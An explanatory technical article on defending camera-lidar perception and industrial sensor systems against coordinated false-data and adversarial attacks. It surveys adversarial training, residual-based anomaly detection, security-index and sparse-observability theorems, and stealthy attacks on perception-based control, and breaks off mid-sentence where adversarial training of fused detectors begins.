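# Defending learned sensing systems against coordinated, physically consistent attacks

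## Learned sensors, coordinated attacks and the two defences

A learned sensing system uses a trained model to turn sensor readings into an estimate of the world, such as a list of the vehicles near a car or the state of a pump. Self-driving cars and drones depend on such systems, and operators of industrial plants use them to monitor equipment. An attacker can make the model give a wrong answer by choosing its input carefully. Engineers often count on a second sensor to catch this, because an object that shows up on only one sensor looks like an error. A coordinated attack undermines that safeguard by changing several inputs together so that they agree with one another.

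The two main defences are adversarial training and anomaly detection. Adversarial training means training the model on inputs altered to make it fail, so that it learns to answer correctly on them. An anomaly detector is a separate component that raises an alarm when readings depart from what a model of normal behaviour predicts. How well either defence works depends on what the attacker can change and on whether the error arises in the model or in the readings.

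### A car and a water plant

Many self-driving cars carry both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser beams. A camera records colour and texture, which suits it to recognising objects, signs and lane markings, but a flat image leaves distance ambiguous, especially for objects that are far away or half hidden. Lidar measures distance accurately, but its points thin out at long range and carry little information about appearance. Cars use both because each sensor helps cover the other's weaknesses, as *SARFusion* (2026), a paper on camera-lidar detection, explains. However, *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) rates both as poor in fog, where radar does well, so they can fail at the same time even without an attacker.

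Sensor fusion combines the readings into one estimate. Wei and colleagues break the process into operations that any fusion system performs in some order: an encoder E extracts features (numerical summaries that the model has learned to compute), a decoder H turns features into an output, and a function G merges whatever it receives. Write D₁ to Dₙ for the raw data from n sensors and Z for the final estimate. What separates the designs is the position of G:

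- Early fusion merges the raw data before the model extracts features: Z = H(E(G(D₁, …, Dₙ))).
- Late fusion merges after feature extraction. Where it merges the features themselves, Z = H(G(E(D₁), …, E(Dₙ))). Wei and colleagues call this version intermediate, and find it the most widely used.
- Where late fusion waits until each sensor has its own finished prediction, Z = G(H(E(D₁)), …, H(E(Dₙ))).

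Early fusion keeps all the detail in the raw data. According to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of detection methods for vehicles, merging finished predictions loses some of that detail but tolerates the failure of one sensor better. Merging predictions also leaves two separate answers that a program can compare. Tolerance of failure does not guarantee tolerance of attack, because a broken camera tends to deliver noise or nothing, while an attacked one can deliver a clear and plausible picture.

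Many of the published experiments use the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a scaled-down but working purification plant. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having six stages and 51 sensors and actuators (valves, pumps and the like), and producing five gallons of treated water a minute. Industrial controllers read the levels and flows and operate the valves and pumps accordingly.

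In the plant, the trained model is usually the anomaly detector, which makes it both a defence and a target, whereas in the car it produces the estimate on which the vehicle acts, and any anomaly detector is an addition. Nijsse and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Theirs takes ten consecutive sets of readings, five seconds apart, and compresses them into 24 numbers before reconstructing them. Because it was trained only on normal operation, it should reconstruct normal readings well and abnormal ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

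Almost every detector uses a residual, the difference between what an instrument measured and what a model predicted it would measure. Ahmed and Zhou (2020) give the standard form in *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*, a survey of systems that join computing to physical processes. The residual is r = y − ŷ, where y is the measurement and ŷ the prediction, and the detector raises an alarm when |r| exceeds a threshold τ. Noise makes the residual nonzero even in a healthy plant, so the choice of τ sets the false alarm rate. Nijsse and colleagues set the autoencoder's threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on clean data, so about one normal window in 200 triggers an alarm.

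### What the attacker can change and know

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. In the usual formulation, the attacker starts from a natural input x and may replace it with any x′ such that D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures how different the two are and ε is the attacker's budget. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel. The budget is meant to be small enough that the right answer stays the same, so a changed prediction must be a mistake.

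Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that this setting is a poor match for real threats but defend it as an exercise, because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. Withstanding small changes does not show that a model will withstand realistic ones.

A threat model sets out the limits placed on the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence itself, because without one no experiment could refute the defender's claim. When a system has several sensors, the threat model must also specify which ones the attacker can alter. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) writes the model as f(x₁, …, xₙ), with one input per sensor, and lets the attacker alter only the sensors in a set I. The limit on the size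 of the change also takes a different form for each sensor. An image attack changes pixel values, whereas a lidar attack in that paper shifts points in three-dimensional space, and there is no natural way to convert between the two measures.

A defence that holds when I contains only the camera may therefore fail when I contains both camera and lidar, even if neither budget has grown. Much of the disagreement between published results on fusion comes from different choices of I.

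Some changes within a numerical budget could never appear in real sensor data. A lidar sends out its beams at fixed angular steps, so arbitrarily displaced points may not correspond to any real scene, as *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) points out. An experiment that permits such changes gives the attacker too much freedom, but its budget may also exclude realistic attacks, because a real object can alter thousands of pixels and points by large amounts.

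The attacker's goal also matters, because hiding a real car and creating a false one are different errors. They require different actions from the attacker and have different consequences on the road. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that cause the intended error, is therefore meaningful only with its threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning machines that act in the world, warns against comparing these rates across threat models or objectives.

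An attack is white-box when the attacker knows the model completely and black-box when the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Security engineers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle, assuming that the attacker knows how a defence works and lacks only a replaceable secret such as a key. Adaptive attacks apply this assumption to testing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is final, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then repairs the defence, the old attack is no longer adaptive and testing has to start again.

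Carlini and colleagues put very little weight on any other kind of test. A known attack with its standard settings was designed against earlier defences, so its failure against a new one is weak evidence that the new defence works. They also hold attackers to the defender's stated claim. If a defender claims protection against changes up to a certain size, a successful attack with larger changes may show that the claim is of little practical use, but does not disprove it.

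### True readings and false readings

In a real-object attack, the attacker places or paints a real object, which the sensors measure accurately but the model misreads. In the best-known example, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs and caused image classifiers to misread them. The camera captures an accurate image of the sign and its stickers, and a human driver can still read the sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists this example among the attacks that people can carry out in the physical world.

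A false-reading attack makes sensors or data links report values that do not match the world. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), describes a sensor as a mapping from a physical stimulus to a number. It covers unintended mappings, through which some other signal can also produce a number. It excludes physical adversarial examples on the ground that they exploit no weakness in the sensor. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also lists adversarial attacks on perception separately from sensor attacks such as spoofing and jamming.

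In an industrial plant, the attacker may not need to touch the sensor. Ahmed and Zhou note that much industrial equipment is old, stays in service for 15 to 20 years and does not authenticate its messages, so a controller cannot be sure that a reading came from the sensor.

One way to sort the cases is to ask what a perfect model would answer, given exactly the readings that the real model received. With the stickered sign, it would be right. If the sensors reported a phantom car in full detail, a perfect model would report a car that matched its input but wasn't on the road. The classic laboratory attack adds a faint pattern to the pixels of a digital image. This makes the readings false, as with the phantom car, but the picture still shows what was there and a perfect model would still be right, so for defence the attack belongs in the same group as the stickered sign.

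Readings are physically consistent when some possible state of the world could have produced them under the known physical laws. Every real-object attack meets this condition because an actual state of the world did produce the readings. Such an attack is also coordinated without extra effort. Researchers who simulate one on a computer have to create the consistency and coordination deliberately. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), for example, requires the simulated changes to the image and to the lidar points to fit a single object, allowing for the two sensors' different positions on the car.

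According to *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), much earlier research on deceiving fused sensors worked by making the sensors disagree. The paper's own experiments instead aim to make camera and lidar agree on an object that does not exist. They inserted a detection in the image and a cluster of lidar points directly, without reproducing the hardware needed to cause them. The experiments therefore test how fusion handles agreement between false inputs, but not how hard it would be to bring about that agreement on a real road.

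### A tank with two instruments

Water makes the idea of consistency easy to compute. Take a tank of constant cross-section A, with water level h, inflow Q_in and outflow Q_out. Because water is conserved, Ahmed and Zhou write

dh/dt = (Q_in − Q_out) / A.

Over a short interval Δt the level should therefore change by (Δt/A)(Q_in − Q_out). Subtract this prediction from the change that the level sensor reports, and the result is the residual of the mass balance:

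r = Δh − (Δt/A)(Q_in − Q_out).

Suppose that A is 2 square metres, that one litre of water flows in every second and that nothing flows out. The level rises by half a millimetre a second, or 2.5 mm over five seconds. Suppose also that the detector tolerates a residual of up to 1 mm. (The figures are invented for illustration. Nijsse and colleagues derive each tolerance from data, as one and a half times the 99.9th percentile of the residuals in normal operation.)

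If an attacker falsifies only the level reading, so that it stays constant while the tank fills, the reported change is zero, the predicted change is 2.5 mm, and the residual of −2.5 mm sets off the alarm. In one such case in the SWaT recordings, a level reading fell steadily while the metered flows were filling the tank, and Nijsse and colleagues show that this violates the balance.

If the attacker instead falsifies both instruments, reporting a constant level and zero inflow, the predicted and reported changes are both zero, and so is the residual. All the readings the detector receives are physically possible for an idle tank with its inlet shut, but the real tank is still filling.

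In general, if the attacker adds a to the reported level change and b to the reported inflow, the residual changes by a − (Δt/A)b, which is zero when a = (Δt/A)b. A combined change that leaves the residual the same, or nearly the same, is a blind direction of the detector. Larger systems can also have blind directions, and theorems on undetectable attacks describe when they exist.

More instruments make the attacker's task harder if some law connects them. Nijsse and colleagues also use relations between actuators and flows. An open valve or running pump should pass roughly its nominal flow, and a stopped pump should pass none. If the plant's records show the inlet valve open, a reported inflow of zero violates this relation even though the mass balance holds. The attacker also has to falsify the valve's reported state, and then anything upstream that depends on it.

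These checks can cover only the parts of the plant that have meters, so a leak in an unmetered pipe does not appear in any of the equations. Ahmed and Zhou state that such checks also fail if the attacker controls all the sensors and actuators.

Physical consistency is thus a weaker property in practice than its definition suggests. No detector compares readings with the whole of physics; it tests the handful of relations that its designers wrote down or that a program extracted from data, each with some tolerance for noise. Readings can break a law that nobody checks. Nijsse and colleagues took this seriously enough to test their own relations against an attacker who knows every one of them, along with its tolerance, and who corrects false data until it passes. (The target there was the data that several plants use to train a shared detector, and not a plant in operation.)

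### The two defences

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly search for altered inputs on which the current model fails, then train it on those inputs with the correct answers attached. The model learns to minimise its worst error within a chosen budget. Vassilev and colleagues count this among the few approaches that have held up against strong attacks, but they also note that the search adds a lot of computation to training and that accuracy on ordinary inputs usually drops. The method requires correct answers for the altered inputs, and it prepares the model for the kinds of change that the developers thought to include. Developers of a fused model must therefore decide whether to alter one sensor at a time or several together.

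An anomaly detector examines the readings, or the model's outputs, for signs that something is wrong, without changing the main model. Its prediction of normal behaviour can come from a physical law, as with the tank, from a network trained on past data, or from another sensor. The detector only raises an alarm, so somebody must decide what to do next. Stopping a water plant is complicated, and the operators' first duty is usually to keep it running, so frequent false alarms may themselves do harm. An attacker can also falsify readings indefinitely without raising an alarm by keeping the residual below the threshold τ, unless the detector adds up small deviations over time.

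### Three kinds of claim

Most of the evidence for either defence is measured robustness, meaning that researchers attack the system and report how often they succeed. This is far more informative than testing on random inputs, because an attacker searches for failures on purpose. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. But researchers usually can't compute the worst case exactly, so a low success rate shows only how well particular attacks did, and a better attack may succeed more often. Vassilev and colleagues describe most progress on defences as empirical in this sense.

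A proof about a model is a stronger claim about a narrower subject. The main example is a certificate, which proves that no change within a stated set can alter a prediction, or move it beyond a stated bound. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) contrasts the guaranteed radius of a certificate with the empirical protection of adversarial training. A certificate covers even attacks not yet invented, provided they stay within the set. However, it concerns only how the model's output depends on its input, not whether the input was true, so the detection of a phantom car can have a valid certificate.

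A proof about a whole system would have to cover how the car or plant behaves. In a car, tracking, prediction, planning and control come between detecting an object and moving the vehicle. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, find that errors pass through these stages only under certain conditions. A false object that appears in a single frame may disappear in tracking, and one far from the car's path may change nothing. Other perception errors spread and grow in the later stages, a danger that Li and colleagues stress. A high attack success rate against an object detector therefore does not show that an attacker could cause a crash, nor does a certificate for that detector show that the car is safe. A system-level proof needs assumptions about every stage, and usually a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls.

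### Which defence could help against which attack

Adversarial training can help as long as the readings still contain enough information to identify what is really there. A better model could still label the stickered sign correctly. The same goes for faint changes to pixels or small shifts of lidar points, even when they affect both sensors at once. But if a complete and detailed phantom produces the same readings as a real car, a model that has learned to ignore the phantom will ignore the real car too.

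Anomaly detectors are most likely to catch false readings that break some relation, such as the tank's level reading that stays constant while the water rises. A check based on physical laws won't flag a real object, because the readings it produces obey those laws. A detector that has learned what scenes normally look like might still flag the object as unusual, but it would then also flag the many unusual but harmless objects found on streets.

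False readings are hardest for both defences to handle when they preserve every relation under test. The defender can then use only inputs outside the attacker's set I that are related to the falsified ones. In the tank, one such input could be the state of the inlet valve, sent over a line that the attacker cannot reach.

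## What theorems say a detector can and cannot see

A detector has only its readings to work from, so it cannot recognize false ones that a genuine change in the world could equally have produced. Theorems about detection identify which false readings these are. Most of this theory concerns linear systems, in which each reading is a weighted sum of the unknown quantities. Power grids and industrial plants are roughly linear near their usual operating point. Cameras are not linear, but the central argument applies to them too.

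### A change that leaves no residual

Operators of a power grid estimate its state from many meters and test how well the readings fit together, mainly to weed out faulty meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows the grid's configuration can get past such tests. Write x for the unknown state, z for the readings, H for the matrix that relates them and e for the measurement errors:

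z = Hx + e.

The estimator chooses the x̂ that makes the squared differences between z and Hx̂ as small as possible, and the detector raises an alarm if the length of z − Hx̂ exceeds a threshold. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, write this least-squares residual as

r = (I − H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ) z.

The matrix in the outer brackets maps every vector of the form Hc to zero. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, the residual therefore stays the same, while the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The altered readings are those the meters would have given if the state had been x + c.

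Suppose two pipes join, with a meter on each and a third on the combined flow. The true flows are 3 and 2, so the meters read (3, 2, 5). If an attacker raises only the first reading by 1, the meters read (4, 2, 5), which no pair of flows fits. The least-squares estimate is about (3.67, 1.67), which misses each reading by a third, so the residual has length 0.577. If the attacker raises both the first and third readings by 1, the meters read (4, 2, 6). Flows of 4 and 2 fit these readings exactly, so the residual is zero even though the estimate is wrong. The attack adds Hc = (1, 0, 1) to the readings and shifts the estimate by c = (1, 0).

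A fourth meter on the first pipe, which the attacker cannot reach, would still read 3, making the readings (4, 2, 6, 3). The best fit is then (3.6, 2.2), and the residual has a length of about 0.775. But the extra meter protects only the first flow. The attacker could instead raise the second and third readings, giving (3, 3, 6, 3), which flows of 3 and 3 fit perfectly. A blind direction remains as long as some nonzero c leaves every protected reading unchanged. To remove all blind directions, the protected readings must determine the state by themselves, which takes at least as many protected meters as unknowns.

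### How many sensors the attacker needs

The security index of a system is the smallest number of sensors an attacker must alter to remain undetectable. For a single set of readings, it equals the smallest number of nonzero entries in Hc over all nonzero c. The three flow meters have an index of 2. Adding a fourth meter on the first pipe would leave the index at 2 if the attacker could reach that meter, because it would add no measurement of the second flow.

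Lee and colleagues prove that, without noise, the detector can catch every attack on up to q sensors exactly when the index is greater than q, or equivalently, when the state can still be determined after losing any q sensors. With noise, an attacker can hide below the alarm threshold but can cause only limited error in the estimate. If the noise at each of p sensors never exceeds v, and every sensor's residual stays within √p · v, the estimate is off by at most a fixed multiple of v. For the three flow meters with one under attack, their formula gives a multiple of about 6.25, so with noise of up to 0.1, the estimate could be wrong by at most about 0.63 without an alarm.

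The guarantee no longer holds once the number of sensors the attacker controls reaches the index, provided they are the right sensors. The attacker can then make c arbitrarily large without changing the residual.

### Readings over time

A detector that remembers earlier readings can test more, because the state has to move according to the plant's own laws. Suppose that the state follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) and the sensors report y(t) = Cx(t), leaving out the known effect of the control commands. False readings y(t) + a(t) fit these equations perfectly if

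a(t) = C Aᵗ s

for some starting discrepancy s. This is Hc again, with the readings from all the time steps stacked into one long vector. The attacker now has to imitate a possible history, whereas a single set of readings only has to match a possible moment.

A car that travels at constant speed and has only a position sensor illustrates the difference. Any two positions fit some constant speed, but a third must fit the same speed, so a detector can see a one-off error of a metre. It can't see an offset that grows steadily from the start, because the readings match those of a car moving at a different speed. If the car also has a speed sensor that the attacker can't reach, the only attack the detector can't see is a constant offset present from the first reading, since a jump partway through would contradict the measured speed.

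Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the general condition when the detector does not know the initial state. An attack u is undetectable if there are two initial states x₁ and x₂ such that

y(x₁, 0, t) = y(x₂, u, t)

at every time t. In words, the record produced by one starting state under attack is identical to the record produced by another with no attack at all. The attack may include false commands to valves and pumps as well as false readings. They show that such attacks exist exactly when the system has invariant zeros. An invariant zero corresponds to a pattern of inputs, growing or decaying at a particular rate, that moves the internal state while the outputs remain at zero. Engineers can compute these zeros from the system's matrices before any attack takes place.

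An earlier paper on the same theory, *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011), compares detectors that test one set of readings at a time with dynamic detectors, which use the equations of motion. Dynamic detectors leave fewer attacks undetectable and may need fewer measurements. But the condition above applies even to a detector that keeps the entire record, so a longer memory cannot make the attacks that satisfy it detectable.

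### Detecting an attack and correcting it

Operators can learn from an alarm that something is wrong without knowing which sensors to believe. Recovering the true state takes more redundancy than detecting the attack.

A system is observable if its readings over some stretch of time determine its state. It is s-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any s sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) explains this property by comparing the sensors to an error-correcting code. Each sensor's record is one letter, so the records from p sensors form a word of p letters, and every possible initial state has its own word. If the system is s-sparse observable, the words for any two different states differ in at least s + 1 letters.

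An attacker who alters k sensors changes k letters. As long as k ≤ θ, the result cannot be the correct word for some other state, and the detector can tell that something is wrong. To correct the error, the defender looks for the valid word closest to the one received. This is certain to work only if the altered word is still closer to the true one than to any other, which requires k < (θ + 1)/2, or equivalently 2k ≤ θ. Without noise, the requirements against an attacker who controls up to s sensors are therefore:

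- s-sparse observability to detect every attack;
- 2s-sparse observability to recover the true state despite every attack.

The factor of two arises because two competing explanations can each involve a different set of s compromised sensors, so together they can account for 2s disagreements.

For example, three identical sensors might measure the same quantity and read 7, 7 and 5. Any one sensor is enough to determine the quantity, so the system is 2-sparse observable. If at most one sensor can be false, the true value is 7. If two might be false, the true value could be 7 or 5, so the defender can detect the attack but can't determine the value. An attacker who controls all three sensors can make them agree, and then there is no alarm.

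Correcting for s attacked sensors requires at least 2s + 1 sensors, because at least one must remain after any 2s are removed. The attacker must therefore control fewer than half. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) works out how many attacked sensors a given linear system can tolerate, which may be well below half. Mishra and colleagues describe a system with five sensors and θ = 3 in which two false sensors are too many, because the same readings fit one initial state with sensors 4 and 5 under attack and another with sensors 2 and 3 under attack.

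*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extends the condition to an attacker who also falsifies up to r of the commands sent to the plant. Recovery is possible if and only if the defender can still determine the state after discarding any 2s sensors and treating any 2r commands as unknown. The half limit still applies to sensors, but some systems can tolerate false values in more than half of their commands.

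Noise makes even the three-sensor case harder, because honest sensors' readings no longer match exactly. Mishra and colleagues run a separate Kalman filter, the standard estimator for noisy linear systems, on every set of sensors that could be entirely honest. They then look for a set whose readings stay consistent with its estimate over a long window. With high probability, the resulting estimation error is no larger than that of the worst set of p − k honest sensors. No method can guarantee a smaller error, since an attacker can make the captured sensors useless by having them report zero. The proof assumes that the same sensors remain under attack throughout and that the attacker cannot predict future noise.

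The number of sets grows quickly. Five sensors with two under attack require ten filters, and 15 with five under attack require 3,003. Mishra and colleagues used a logic solver to cut the search time about tenfold at that size, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating such attacks among the topics that deserve more attention.

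All of these positive results rely on equations that give each sensor's expected reading in each state. Engineers can write such equations for a tank, but nobody can write them for everything a camera might record on a street. It is therefore hard to establish that a perception system has the redundancy the theorems require.

### A claim to pass the half limit

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Wei Liu, 2025) seems to contradict the half limit. It states that s-sparse observability is enough to correct s attacked sensors, even when they outnumber the unattacked ones, and describes the older conditions as conservative.

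The two results are compatible because Liu's theorem is weaker than its description suggests. The method computes one candidate state for each possible set of attacked sensors, and the theorem proves that the true state is among these candidates. But correction, by the definition Liu takes from Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, requires a single function of the readings that returns the true state under every attack. In one of Liu's examples, two of three sensors give false readings and the candidates are (1, 2), (4, 2) and (3, 2). The first is correct, but the readings give no way to identify it. Liu acknowledges that the true state can't be identified if it appears only once among the candidates.

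Liu then offers two ways to narrow the list. The first requires extra redundancy and looks for a candidate that appears repeatedly. The second discards candidates that break the equations of motion. Liu proves that the first fails if enough false candidates agree with one another, and that the second fails if a false candidate obeys the equations. Liu considers this very hard for an attacker to arrange.

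A coordinated attack does this, though, and it happens by accident in the three-sensor example, where the false offsets are constant and both wrong candidates keep obeying the equations indefinitely. In a larger demonstration, four of the six sensors were false and carried unrelated signals. The true state appeared twice among the six candidates and no false value was repeated, so the method found it. If the four had all described the same false state, they would have produced four matching candidates against two. Liu's methods can thus recover the state when a majority of sensors are false but disagree with one another, but the 2s condition still applies when the false sensors agree.

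### Controllers that rely on learned perception

The results so far mostly concern linear systems and instruments with known equations. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) study a plant or vehicle whose dynamics may be nonlinear and whose controller uses camera images along with ordinary sensors. They ask when an attacker could drive the system into an unsafe state without being detected by any possible anomaly detector.

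To cover every detector at once, they define stealth in terms of probabilities. Let P be the distribution of the detector's inputs in normal operation and Q their distribution under attack. A detector's false alarm rate is its chance of raising an alarm under P, and its true detection rate is its chance of raising one under Q. A detector that raises alarms at random has equal rates. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector does better than random, and ε-stealthy if no detector's true detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by more than ε.

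The Neyman-Pearson lemma makes this definition workable. It identifies the test with the smallest total error, which compares how probable the data are under P and under Q. A limit on that test is a limit on all of them, and the limit turns out to be the total variation distance between the distributions:

(true detection rate) − (false alarm rate) ≤ TV(Q, P) = ½ ∫ |q − p|.

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It is awkward to compute for a long record, so Khazraei and colleagues bound it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of difference, which they can add up one time step at a time. An attack is ε-stealthy if

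KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/(1 − ε²)).

For ε = 0.1, the divergence over the whole record must stay below about 0.01. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate would then catch at most 15% of such attacks.

In these attacks, the controller receives readings that describe a fake state. For a car, the images show the road as it would look from a slightly wrong position, and the other sensors' readings match that position. The controller steers the fake state back to normal, as designed, so the record resembles ordinary driving. The readings don't show the difference between the real and fake states, so the controller can't correct it, and the difference evolves as the plant would without control.

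This explains why unstable plants are vulnerable. An upright pendulum falls over without control, so a tiny discrepancy grows. A discrepancy that starts at 0.001 and grows by 10% a step passes 1 after 73 steps. In a stable plant, it would shrink instead. Because the discrepancy starts small, ordinary noise also hides the beginning of the attack.

A better controller can make the attack easier to hide. If the controlled system settles quickly, the fake state soon becomes almost indistinguishable from a normal one, and the main theorem's conditions are easier to meet. In the linear case, a more accurate perception network can also make the attack easier to hide. Large perception errors can remove the attacker's guarantee of stealth, but they also make the controller perform worse when there is no attack.

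How stealthy an attack can be also depends on what the attacker knows. Khazraei and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the plant behaves without control. If the attacker can also estimate the plant's current state, and the estimate is exact, the attack can come as close to strict stealth as desired. Without any estimate, pushing a nonlinear plant further from its target weakens the guarantee of stealth. On a linear plant, the attacker doesn't need an estimate. The attacker never needs to know the perception network, so keeping it secret is no defence.

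Their first case study is a simulated pendulum whose controller uses camera images and a measurement of angular velocity. The attacks drove the rod into the unsafe region. The detector's residual stayed at its normal level when the attacker's estimate of the state was accurate enough, and rose as the estimate got worse. In the second case study, a controller tries to keep a simulated car in its lane at 25 metres a second while the attacker falsifies both the images and the heading. The researchers set two standard detectors to a false alarm rate of 5% each, including CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time. Over 1,000 runs, the car drifted out of position, and both detectors raised alarms as often after the attack began as before it.

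The car's position error grows in proportion to time, which is slower than the error growth of an unstable pendulum but apparently still enough. At that speed, a heading error of a thousandth of a radian moves the car sideways by 2.5 cm every second.

The results have several limits. The conditions are only sufficient, so a system that fails to meet them may still be vulnerable. Khazraei and colleagues expect that plants which are stable without control would resist the attack, but they do not analyze this formally. They also doubt that an attacker could deliver suitable images by physical means, such as shining lasers at a sensor, and instead assume that the attacker has compromised the camera's software or its connection to the controller. In the simulations, the detectors received the estimated position and the heading, not the image. The theorem would extend to a detector that inspects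 every pixel only if the false image exactly matched what the camera would have recorded from the fake position. Shifting a real image sideways may leave traces of the editing.

### The argument without the equations

One argument underlies all these results, and it doesn't depend on linearity or on any particular kind of sensor. It has four premises:

1. The world is in state A, and a different state B is also possible.
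2. The attacker controls every input whose readings would differ between A and B.
3. The attacker makes those inputs report what they would have reported in B.
4. The detector's decision depends only on the readings.

The detector therefore receives the same data in A under attack as it would in B with no attack. It must make the same decision in both cases or, if it uses random numbers, raise an alarm with the same probability. It would then raise false alarms in B as often as it catches the attack in A.

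A detector cannot distinguish a phantom car from a real one if both produce the same sensor input. This is true whether the detector is a page of equations or a neural network trained on a billion examples, because either one computes a function of its input, and a function gives only one answer for each input. Adversarial training doesn't help, because the trained detector still computes a function of the same input.

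The conclusion is limited because the defender may be willing to accept false alarms in B. If a tank has never been empty in ten years of operation, an alarm on every report of an empty tank will cause very few false alarms. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to imitate a state that is both physically possible and common. Khazraei and colleagues' definition requires this because it compares distributions. The Hc condition only ensures that the false readings fit the equations, so a detector that has learned the usual range of flows could reject a consistent report of an absurd flow. Learned detectors also have blind directions, however.

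The argument also has no bearing on real-object attacks, since their readings are true.

### Where the premises can fail

The most demanding premise is that the attacker controls every relevant input, meaning every input whose reading would differ between A and B. Protecting a thermometer does not help detect an attack on the flow meters, whereas one protected flow meter exposed the attack on the first pipe. The security index quantifies this requirement. A low index is a warning, but a high one is reassuring only if the sensors must be captured separately and each is hard to capture. If ten sensors send their data through one computer, an attacker who controls that computer controls the data from all ten.

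Attackers also need an accurate model of how the readings relate to one another. Suppose the attacker of the flow meters underestimates the third meter's response by 10%, and adds 0.9 to its reading when 1 was needed. The residual is then 0.058, which is a tenth of what it was when the attacker changed only the first reading, and probably too small to trigger an alarm. The residual grows in proportion to the error in the attacker's model, and the detector can detect that error only if the errors in its own model and instruments are smaller. Attackers find it much harder to be accurate enough with cameras, because they need a convincing image of a scene that isn't there.

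Noise can hide a small mismatch between the false readings and those of B, but not indefinitely if the mismatch persists. An offset one tenth as large as the noise's standard deviation is too small to notice in a single reading, but in the average of 1,000 independent readings it is about three standard errors. This is why detectors that add up small deviations can catch slow attacks. Averaging does not help against the false flows of 4 and 2, because they fit the equations exactly and leave no mismatch to find.

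An imperfect imitation therefore becomes easier to detect the longer it runs. Khazraei and colleagues point out that an attack could meet an earlier definition of stealth and still be detected eventually, because that definition let the KL divergence grow steadily. Their own definition limits the total divergence over the whole record. An attacker with an exact estimate of the state can meet it because the mismatch dies away as the controller operates. If the estimate is inexact, some mismatch persists, and their bound on the divergence gets looser the longer the attack lasts.

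The start of an attack can also reveal it. If the detector knows the exact state when the attack begins, the false readings must depart from a known history, and without noise the detector can see even the smallest jump. The undetectable attacks of Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo stay hidden at the start because the detector doesn't know the initial state. Those of Khazraei and colleagues stay hidden because they begin with a change small enough to be masked by noise.

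### Protected sensors and watermarks

Defenders can prevent an attacker from controlling every relevant input by protecting some of the sensors. As the flow example shows, they should choose these sensors so that any change of state that matters for safety alters at least one protected reading. Complete protection needs enough meters to determine the whole state, but a defender who worries only about an overflow may need just one reliable level sensor. If that sensor is accurate to within 5 cm, an attacker can still misstate the level, but only by about 5 cm.

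Cryptographic authentication can show that a reading came from the right instrument and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the instrument measured the real world. For example, a satellite-positioning receiver that picks up false signals will send an authentic but wrong position. Using two sensors that rely on different physical effects and send their data by different routes helps, because the attacker must attack both successfully and keep the two results consistent.

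Physical watermarking drops the assumption that the detector has only the readings. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands, and the detector checks that the readings respond to it. This works well against replay attacks, which Mo and Sinopoli studied in 2009. In a replay attack, the attacker plays back old readings, which contain the response to an old signal rather than the current one.

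Watermarking works less well against an attacker who can read the true data as they arrive. In a linear plant, that attacker can add the discrepancy C Aᵗ s to the current readings. The true readings already contain the response to the watermark, so the false ones also contain the response the detector checks for. The attacks on ordinary sensors in Khazraei and colleagues' paper have this additive form. Watermarking therefore requires an attacker to read and alter live data quickly enough, instead of just writing false data.

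Adding a random signal to the commands also disturbs the plant slightly all the time, and it tests only quantities that the commands affect. A small random steering movement should shift the apparent position of everything in a car's camera image, so the test would catch a crude phantom pedestrian that stays fixed in the image, but it would miss one that moves correctly with the rest of the scene, because whether a pedestrian is on the road does not depend on the steering.

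## Experiments with adversarial training on several sensors

Adversarial training can't help against a perfect phantom, because nothing in the sensor data distinguishes it from a real object. But when an attack puts a strange object on a car's roof, the camera and lidar still record the car, so a detector could learn to find it. Several groups have trained fused detectors against attacks of this second kind, with results ranging from a large improvement to worse performance than before the training.

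### The formula and the training loop

Adversarial training is a minimum over a maximum: developers look for the model whose worst case is least bad. Wang, Wu and colleagues, whose *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* supplied the set I of sensors open to attack, write the problem for n sensors as

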